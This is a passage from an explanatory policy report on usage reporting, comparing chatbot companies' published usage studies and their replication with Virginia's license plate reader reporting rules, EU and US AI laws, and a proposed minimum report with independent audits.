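On this evidence, emotional use is a small share of what people do with general-purpose chatbots, probably between 2 and 4 percent, although a large minority of American adults use them this way at least occasionally. The companies' percentages don't measure how common AI companionship is overall, because they leave out apps built for companionship, even those that run on the companies' own models.

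### What company figures leave out

Companion apps that use a model through an API are one of several kinds of use that company analyses commonly omit.

| Left out | How this can distort the results |
|---|---|
| Business accounts | Understates work |
| API traffic | Hides what other companies' apps do with the model |
| Customers whose data the company doesn't keep | May hide sensitive work, such as legal or medical work |
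| Deleted chats | May understate embarrassing or intimate uses |
| Messages the software can't classify | Inflates the shares of the remaining categories |
| Categories the company doesn't publish | Leaves readers unable to tell rare uses from absent ones |

Every company includes at least some of these in something it publishes. Anthropic includes some API traffic in its reports, and OpenAI covers business customers in a separate report, *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work*. In a department's first three months with ChatGPT, programming is among the four leading uses, along with writing, research and analysis. A reader of only the consumer study would expect programming to be a minor use everywhere.

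Suppose the missing traffic is a quarter of all ChatGPT use. If none of it is programming, programming's overall share is 4.2 × 0.75, or about 3 percent. If all of it is, the share is about 28 percent. Outsiders can't narrow this range without knowing how much traffic is missing and something about what it contains.

Deleted chats are harder to allow for, because a sample drawn after OpenAI has removed them would miss them. If people are more likely to delete chats about private matters, such as an affair, than chats about work, the remaining sample will overstate the share of use that is for work. A survey might partly correct this, but only if people tell an interviewer about the kinds of chats they delete.

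Unclassified messages can change the results even when the company has all the data. OpenRouter's study excluded labels in which the classifier had less than 50 percent confidence and omitted the "Others" category from most charts. If that removed 30 percent of traffic, a use reported at 50 percent would be 35 percent of the total, plus its share of the removed traffic.

### Who decides what to publish

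Companies also choose which accurate figures to release. Zao-Sanders points out that they often publish research because it serves their interests, and that usage reports tend to emphasize growth and success. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which introduces the study by Chatterji and colleagues, says the spread of ChatGPT supports the company's belief that access to AI should be "a basic right," but the usage figures don't establish that.

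A dispute inside OpenAI illustrates this concern. Four unnamed people told Wired that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this contributed to at least two employees leaving, including Tom Cunningham, a coauthor of the ChatGPT usage study. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI says it has only expanded the economic research team's scope.

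OpenAI is accused of withholding research, but nobody in these accounts says it falsified its usage figures. Some of what it has published is unflattering, including the estimate that over a million users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A company that wanted only to sell ChatGPT to businesses would be unlikely to announce that 73 percent of messages have nothing to do with work. But we can't judge how selective a company is from the results it chose to release.

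The companies can answer that they release data and methods as well as conclusions. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Anthropic published data with its September 2025 index on usage by task for Claude.ai and its API and on how people collaborate with Claude on each task, along with documentation of its methods. The geographic data covered only Claude.ai.

Outside researchers can compare a company's published figures with their own estimates, find arithmetic mistakes or test a different interpretation of the data. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compared its estimates of how exposed national economies are to AI with Anthropic's figures for 114 countries, OpenAI's rankings of 88 and Microsoft's adoption rates for 106. Researchers can't use totals to check whether the conversations labeled "programming" were really about programming, or whether the company drew its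 sample fairly.

### Attempts at replication

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent replication. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, they used WildChat to try to reproduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings about work. Their funding included a gift from OpenAI, but they published their code and used public data, so others can repeat the analysis.

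The researchers began with 1.67 million unique English conversations and used a language model to identify those relevant to work, which classified 47.2 percent as relevant. They then converted each of these into a one-sentence request, found the three most similar tasks in the O\*NET database of occupations, and used another model to discard poor matches. This left about 15 percent of the work conversations without a task.

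The split between work and other uses almost exactly matches OpenAI's figure for June 2024, when 53 percent of messages were unrelated to work. The match is encouraging but partly luck. WildChat's operators had removed toxic conversations from this version, and those were probably mostly sexual, so restoring them would raise the share unrelated to work. The collection also runs into 2025, and by then OpenAI's figure had risen well above 53 percent.

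The broad pattern of occupations in WildChat also resembles Anthropic's, with heavy use in computing, business and the arts, and surprisingly little in law. But the arts came first in WildChat, and computing came first in Anthropic's data. Nearly all of OpenAI's leading work activities appeared in WildChat's top ten, except working with computers.

The largest disagreement is about how deeply AI has entered each occupation. Somerstep and colleagues found AI use in at least three-quarters of the tasks in 0.4 percent of occupations, while Anthropic estimated 4 percent. This measure is very sensitive to how easily a study detects each task. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks and people use AI for all of them, but each task has a 90 percent chance of appearing often enough in the sample to count. The occupation will pass the three-quarters test 99 percent of the time. If the chance for each task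 is 60 percent, it will pass 13 percent of the time.

Somerstep and colleagues lowered the minimum number of conversations per task to allow for their smaller sample, but that may not have removed the problem. The two teams also used different software to match conversations with tasks. Somerstep and colleagues tested how well each program's similarity measure agreed with O\*NET's own groupings, and found correlations of only 0.25 for their program and 0.2 for Anthropic's, where 1 would be perfect. The tenfold gap is therefore a good reason not to rely on either figure, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

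Repeating a company's study with different conversations can't verify the company's original count. An auditor would need access to the logs to do that, and no outside body appears to have published such an audit for any major chatbot. The three research groups that designed studies with Anthropic in 2026 came closest, but Anthropic supplied the sample. If it had left out an important group of users, the researchers would have had no way to find out.

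## What usage reports oversight could require

AI companies publish usage figures voluntarily and choose what to include. A legislature can instead make reporting a condition of using a tool, as Maryland did for police facial recognition. Virginia's rules for license plate readers are more detailed, and anyone designing a usage report for chatbots can learn from both their strengths and their gaps.

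### Virginia's rules for plate readers

The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* lets police search plate reader data in criminal investigations where they reasonably suspect that somebody committed a crime, and in active investigations into missing or endangered people or people connected with human trafficking. Police can also receive automatic alerts about those people, wanted people, and stolen cars and plates.

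These limits are looser than they sound, because a criminal investigation can concern any state law or local ordinance. A search over loud music may be legal in a town where loud music is a crime. Virginia therefore relies more on its reports than on its list of purposes to show how much searching is over minor matters.

Officers must enter the purpose of each search, the offense type if it is a criminal case, and a case or call number. The audit trail stores these with the officer's username, the time and the plate. Police must delete the camera data after 21 days and the audit trail after two years, unless the records are needed for an ongoing case. Each department must audit its own use at least every 30 days.

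The law exempts the audit trail from public records requests, so outsiders can't see it. *Some Virginia lawmakers want more transparency for data* (Pope, 2026) describes legislators who are unhappy with this secrecy. The public instead gets a yearly summary from each department. The first summaries are due on April 1, 2027, according to *General Assembly Sets Limits, Reporting Rules for License Plate Reader Systems* (The Virginian Review, 2026), and the State Police must combine them into a statewide report by July 1.

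Each department must report how many searches it ran and for which purposes and offenses. It must also list its cameras, the agencies that can access its data, the outside requests it received and any unauthorized use it identified. For traffic stops that began with an alert, it must report the reason for the alert and the driver's race, ethnicity, age and gender. It must report the same personal details for people charged as a result of a search.

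The Virginia State Police's *Automated License Plate Reader Reporting Requirements* (2025) includes the form for these reports. The form has seven purpose codes: missing person, endangered person, human trafficking, wanted person, stolen vehicle, stolen plate and "other criminal investigation." Criminal investigations also need one of 31 offense types, which range from homicide to loitering and include a catch-all, "All Other Offenses." Departments fill in the form every quarter with data from their vendor.

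The Virginia State Police have also linked plate readers to two databases they already keep, according to their *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Division Newsletter* (2026). When a department reports one of the more serious offenses, it must mark whether it used a plate reader to investigate. When officers record a traffic stop, they can enter a plate reader alert as the reason.

The mark on crime records makes it possible to count crimes as well as searches. Virginia police recorded 2,040 robberies in the first nine months of 2025. If a later report listed 5,000 searches for robbery, overseers could use the crime records to tell whether those searches concerned 1,500 robberies or 50.

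But the mark is required only for what the police call Group A offenses, which leave out disorderly conduct, trespassing and liquor violations. The uses that critics find most trivial will therefore be counted as searches but not as investigations. The mark also shows only that police used a plate reader, not whether it helped. The State Police plan to use the same crime records to count people charged "as a result of" a search, so the count could include everyone charged in a case where somebody ran a plate.

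### Searches that fit no category

VCIJ found that vague reasons were common in the law's first months, but the form has no code for them or for searches that the law forbids. The State Police accept only the listed purposes and offenses.

Suppose a department ran 1,000 searches, including 200 for stolen vehicles and 200 with only "inv" listed as the reason. If a clerk files the "inv" searches under "All Other Offenses," the report will show 200 searches for miscellaneous crimes that may never have happened. If the clerk drops them, the total falls to 800, and the share for stolen vehicles rises from 20 to 25 percent. Readers of the report couldn't tell which the clerk had done.

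A forbidden search is just as easy to miss in the report. A check on where a pupil lives, for example, could be recorded as fraud. The report includes a separate count of unauthorized uses, but only of those the department has identified.

The catch-all category may be large. In the first nine months of 2025, Virginia police made 80,204 arrests for less serious offenses, known as Group B, and 52,747 of them (66 percent) were for "All Other Offenses." Searches may be distributed differently, but a category that covers two-thirds of minor arrests is a poor way to find out which minor matters police run searches for.

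Virginia handles missing information better in its traffic-stop database. Officers who record a stop can enter a person's race and ethnicity as "unknown," and they did so for 38,757 people in 2024. In 2025, the State Police began reviewing these entries every month and contacting departments with unusually many. Search purposes could be handled the same way, with an "unknown" code and someone who questions departments that overuse it.

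Some of the codes also overlap. An officer looking for a stolen car could choose "stolen vehicle," or "other criminal investigation" with motor vehicle theft as the offense. If 12 percent of searches went into the first and 13 percent into the second, a reader who looked only at the first would miss about half of the state's searches for stolen cars. Searches for abducted children, the use that advocates cite most often, are even harder to find. They will have no line of their own, because they could fall under missing person, endangered person or kidnapping, and none of those codes separates children from adults.

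The law doesn't require a count of alerts either, only of the vehicles police stopped because of them. In a town like Loganville, Georgia, whose cameras sent over 11,000 alerts in a month, the report would leave out nearly all of them. The required report also omits how many days of history each search covered, which matters for privacy even when the search has a good purpose.

### What Virginia's surveys found

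The Virginia State Crime Commission, which advises the legislature and consists mostly of legislators, surveyed police about the new law and published the results in January 2026. Only 70 percent of agencies with plate readers answered. Of those, 26 had no written policy, 33 kept data longer than 21 days, and 20 gave agencies in other states continuous access. VCIJ also found, in the logs it examined, that Virginia agencies were sharing data with 800 agencies outside the state, according to WHRO.

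*Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* (Cline, 2026) covers the commission's second survey, published in November. Nearly every agency answered this time, and the numbers were much lower.

| Problem reported | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 26 | 6 |
| Data kept over 21 days | 33 | 7 |
| Continuous access for other states' police | 20 | 4 |

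More answers would normally turn up more violations, so the improvement among the agencies that answered both times is probably at least as large as the table suggests. But the departments reported all the figures themselves, and by November they knew which answers amounted to admitting a violation. The commission's staff couldn't determine whether agencies complied with every part of the law. The surveys also can't separate the effect of being counted from the effects of news coverage and criminal penalties.

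A count of violations depends on what is counted. Cline describes about 20 reported incidents of unauthorized use. All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026) describes 20 agencies that admitted sharing data unlawfully. One agency can be responsible for many incidents, so the two figures imply different things about how widespread the problem is.

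The count also depends on how one reads the law. It bars police from sharing data with any "database" of another state or a federal agency but, as Cline points out, doesn't expressly forbid giving the data directly to an out-of-state or federal officer. Anton Bell, a prosecutor on the commission, considers that a violation unless the outside agency has a court order or subpoena. After a shooting at Old Dominion University, a local officer gave plate reader data to the FBI without either, and the prosecutor there declined to bring charges. Anyone who includes that case in a total of misuse should say so, because most people would consider it different from stalking a former partner. More than half of the admitted violations seem to have been of this kind, with data going to outside police during criminal investigations.

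Only two people have faced charges. The commission now recommends that officers who break the sharing rules lose their certification and that agencies pay $5,000 for each record they share unlawfully. A department that discovered it had unlawfully shared 1,000 records would owe $5 million, which gives departments a strong reason not to look for violations. A legislature can reduce this problem by fining departments less for violations they find and report themselves, and more for failing to run the required audits.

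### Rules for AI systems

The European Union's AI Act has a reporting duty similar to Virginia's, but it covers only biometric identification, such as matching faces. The Act has separate rules for searches of recorded images and for live systems that scan people as they pass.

For recorded images, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires police to document each use in the case file and show it to regulators on request. Police must also send regulators an annual report on their use, without sensitive operational data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. For live identification, the European Commission's *Recital 36* says police should notify regulators of each use, and regulators should report yearly to the Commission. None of these provisions requires a table of purposes like the one in Virginia's form. A regulator could ask for one, but a police force could also comply by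 reporting only the total number of uses.

The duties for recorded images were due to apply from August 2026. The EU then passed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for this class of high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A first annual report is therefore unlikely before 2028.

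The AI Act also requires companies that sell high-risk systems to monitor them in use, to check that they still perform properly and meet the rules. A company could do this thoroughly without working out what share of use went to each purpose. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall under a different part of the act, which covers how companies build, test and document their models.

The main American laws on advanced AI are designed to address rare catastrophes, which would hardly show up in a usage distribution. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must also list its *intended* uses, but this list describes the company's plans rather than what customers did. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires safety plans and prompt reports of serious incidents.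 Neither law requires developers to report a usage distribution.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of the AI systems they use, with a description of each system's purpose. Each system gets one entry, whether one employee opened it twice or it screens millions of travelers. A reader can learn from an inventory that an agency has facial recognition, but not whether the agency mostly uses it at borders or in theft investigations.

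Legislatures therefore require usage distributions mainly for police surveillance. Virginia and Maryland require them, as does the federal wiretap law. None of the American AI laws above requires them, and the EU's biometric reports may or may not eventually include them.

### Proposals for AI companies

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called for such reports in June 2023, in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*. They modeled the proposal on social media companies' reports, which count the harmful posts those companies find. They wanted AI companies to disclose how often people used their products in ways that could cause harm, including by relying on them for expert advice. These disclosures would show what share of total use each worrying use made up, but not the full distribution of uses.

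Later that year, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including some about use. None of the ten published usage reports or named the industries its model affected. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have since published large usage studies, but the 2025 edition of the index still put use and impact after release among the subjects on which developers disclosed least. Because an index like this scores companies on what they publish, it can't show whether the published usage shares are right.

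Oversight could also give researchers access to usage data instead of totals. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Anthropic voluntarily provided a similar kind of access for chatbots in 2026, when it opened studies to three outside groups. Access lets researchers ask questions that no reporting form anticipated, while a form produces the same figures every year, even when no researcher is interested. An overseer would want both, but the form is much easier to require.

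Virginia legislators are also considering two bills from Delegate Jackie Glass that would set up statewide oversight, operating standards and training for license plate readers. *As Virginia eyes stricter rules for license plate readers* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that others favor a statewide ban.

### A minimum report

A usage report should begin by stating what it counts and the total. It should use two units, because a single one can mislead. Police can count searches and investigations, as Woodburn did by grouping its searches by case number. Virginia's officers already have to enter a case or call number, so the second count would take little extra work. Chatbot companies can count conversations and users, which would show whether emotional conversations come from many people or only a few.

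The overseer should write the list of purposes and keep it stable. The list should include the uses that people argue about, even if they are rare. For plate readers, these would be searches related to abducted children, immigration enforcement, protests and school residency. For chatbots, they might include help with advanced science and suicidal crises. Reports should give each of these uses its own count, even when it is zero, because readers can't tell whether a use grouped under "other" is absent or common, and each side will assume what suits it.

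A usage report should list the share of use that nobody could classify alongside the share for each purpose, so that readers can work out how far each figure might be off. It should also list what it excludes and give the size of each exclusion. For example, a chatbot company could disclose that its figures leave out business accounts and the API, which together make up 40 percent of traffic. Even if the company can't reveal what those customers do, readers would know that the published shares describe only 60 percent of use.

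Police departments can track outcomes more easily than chatbot companies can. A department can record whether each investigation that used the tool ended in an arrest, produced a lead, found nothing or has no stated result. These figures wouldn't prove that the tool caused the results, but counting the searches that found nothing would make them more informative than a list of successes. A chatbot company rarely learns what happens after a conversation ends and would need follow-up surveys to find out, so its yearly report could reasonably leave outcomes to separate studies.

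A usage report should give the number of searches reviewed, how the reviewers chose them, and what test they used to identify improper ones. A count of misuse means little without this information. If one department reviews 400 searches and finds four improper ones, and another finds none because it reviewed none, the second looks better in a table that gives only the number found.

Last, an independent auditor should reclassify a random sample. If a police department reports that 40 percent of its searches were for theft, 35 percent for drugs and 25 percent for all other offenses, the auditor would draw 100 searches at random from each category and read the case files.

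| Reported purpose | Reported share | Theft | Drugs | Other crime | No case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 40% | 90 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Drugs | 35% | 10 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| All other offenses | 25% | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Corrected share | | 47% | 40% | 5% | 8% |

If *q*ⱼ is the reported share of category *j*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of its sampled files that really concern purpose *i*, the corrected share of that purpose is

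*p*ᵢ = *q*₁*a*ᵢ₁ + *q*₂*a*ᵢ₂ + … + *q*ₖ*a*ᵢₖ

For drugs this is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40. The correction moves most of "all other offenses" into theft and drugs. It also shows that about 8 percent of searches, plus or minus three points, were not linked to any case, which the department's own categories did not show at all.

The same arithmetic works for a chatbot, but the auditor would have to read private conversations. The auditor could read only those of users who consent, though this sample would be less typical. Alternatively, the auditor could run a different classifier inside the company's systems and see only how often it disagrees with the company's classifier. This is a weaker check because both classifiers can make the same mistakes. In either case, the auditor, not the company, should draw the sample from a list that includes every product. Otherwise, the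 company might remove awkward conversations first, and the auditor would confirm the labels only on those that remain.

The table compares these items with what existing arrangements provide. The EU column covers police searches of recorded images, and the chatbot column covers the studies that companies publish voluntarily.

| Item | Virginia plate readers | Maryland face searches | US wiretaps | EU face searches | SB 53 and RAISE | Chatbot studies |
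|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | Searches | Searches | Wiretap orders | Not specified | None | Messages or conversations |
| Total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified | No | Sometimes |
| Purposes | Yes | By crime | By crime | Not specified | No | Yes |
| Unclassified share | No | No | No | Not specified | No | Sometimes |
| Exclusions | Partly | No | Yes | Not specified | No | Usually, without sizes |
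| Outcomes | Charges and stops | Matches pursued | Arrests and convictions | Not specified | No | Rarely |
| Misuse found | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified | Serious incidents only | Separately |
| Independently recoded sample | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The bottom row is the most serious gap, because the recoded sample is the only item that can be used to check the others. Virginia could fill it without collecting new data, since the audit trail already links each search to a case or call number. The statewide report on 2026 is due in July 2027, and police must start deleting that year's audit trail in January 2028, so an auditor would have about six months to work with the full year's records.

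### Objections to compulsory reports

Some opposition to usage reports comes from concern for the privacy of the people counted. In a small county, a report of one trafficking search and one stop, with the driver's age and race, could let neighbors identify someone. Virginia forbids departments to post personal or case information, and it could also merge small departments' figures or publish their details only in the statewide report. For chatbots, the arithmetic of differential privacy shows that a table of twenty broad purposes poses a negligible privacy risk. The recoded sample does intrude on privacy, but only slightly if an auditor reads 1,000 conversations from people who have agreed.

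Police also worry that reports could tip off suspects. That is a strong reason not to release a live search log with plates in it, but a weak argument against publishing annual totals. Federal prosecutors have reported the offenses behind their wiretaps for over half a century, even though wiretaps depend on secrecy far more than plate searches do. Even a total may give something away in a few cases, such as when a small town reports a single terrorism search. Both Virginia and the EU let police leave out sensitive information. But police could use such an exemption to withhold anything if they didn't have to report how much they left out, so a department that withholds 30 searches should publish that number and have the auditor read those files.

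Cost is a fair concern for small police departments. Counting searches takes little work once software records a purpose for each one, but recoding the sample takes more. If reading a case file takes 20 minutes, 300 files take 100 hours. Doing that for all 191 Virginia agencies that use plate readers would take about 19,000 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time auditors. Picking 20 agencies at random each year would require only about one auditor, and every department would know it might be picked. Large AI companies have less reason to object. Anthropic's estimate for Clio implies that classifying a million conversations costs about $500. A start-up with a few thousand users could be exempt.

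AI companies might also argue that a usage distribution is a trade secret, since competitors could use it to decide which customers to pursue. The largest companies have weakened this argument by publishing their own distributions. It still has some force for a company whose API has one dominant customer, because a sudden rise in legal work, for example, could reveal a contract. Delaying publication by six months would remove much of the data's commercial value, and companies could give the exact totals to a regulator while publishing only shares. With either measure, the public could still learn what the product is mostly used for.

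Gaming is a harder problem, because people will adjust how they produce a number once it has consequences. An officer who knows that residency checks look bad can select "fraud" as the purpose instead, and a company that wants to look useful to science can define science broadly enough to include homework. Fixed definitions help prevent the company's tactic, and when a category does change, requiring figures under both the old and new definitions for a year makes a decline harder to hide. Only the case files help detect the officer's false entry, and even they can't expose a false case that somebody has built carefully. A report will always measure honest use better than dishonest use, so an overseer who wants to catch stalkers also needs targeted audits.

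The most fundamental criticism is that reporting does too little. Ban the Cams' *Surveillance Supporters Tout Police Audit Logs But They're Not an Effective Check* (2025), a campaign site's summary of an ACLU article, calls the logs "accountability theater," because officers supply their own reasons and learn from each exposure to be less candid. At the Virginia commission's November meeting, Tamara Lewis of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued for requiring warrants and storing data for much less time. A warrant requires a judge's approval before a search, whereas a report describes the search up to 18 months later.

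Critics are probably right that requiring a warrant to search weeks of somebody's movements would prevent more abuse than requiring a report. An officer who will type "welfare check" as the reason for looking up a girlfriend may hesitate to swear to that reason in front of a judge. Publishing figures also doesn't guarantee reform. Congress kept delayed-notice warrants even after published figures showed that only a small share of them involved terrorism.

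But those warrants also show why a warrant requirement needs a count of applications and denials. Federal judges turned down fewer than 3 in 1,000 applications between 2006 and 2012, a figure known only because Congress required the reports. The low rate could mean that agents prepared their cases well or that judges approved almost anything.

Counting how often exceptions are used matters even more. In November 2026 Virginia's commission recommended that the legislature let police share plate reader data with federal and out-of-state agencies without a court order when somebody faces an imminent threat of bodily harm. Bell, who proposed this, argued that a warrant can take too long, particularly on weekends when no judge is available. State Senator Scott Surovell replied that deciding what counts as an emergency can be complicated. If police used the exception for 2 percent of the data they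 shared, it would look like the emergency measure Bell described, but at 60 percent, most sharing would happen without a court order. All Virginia News does not mention any requirement in the proposal that police report how often they use the exception.
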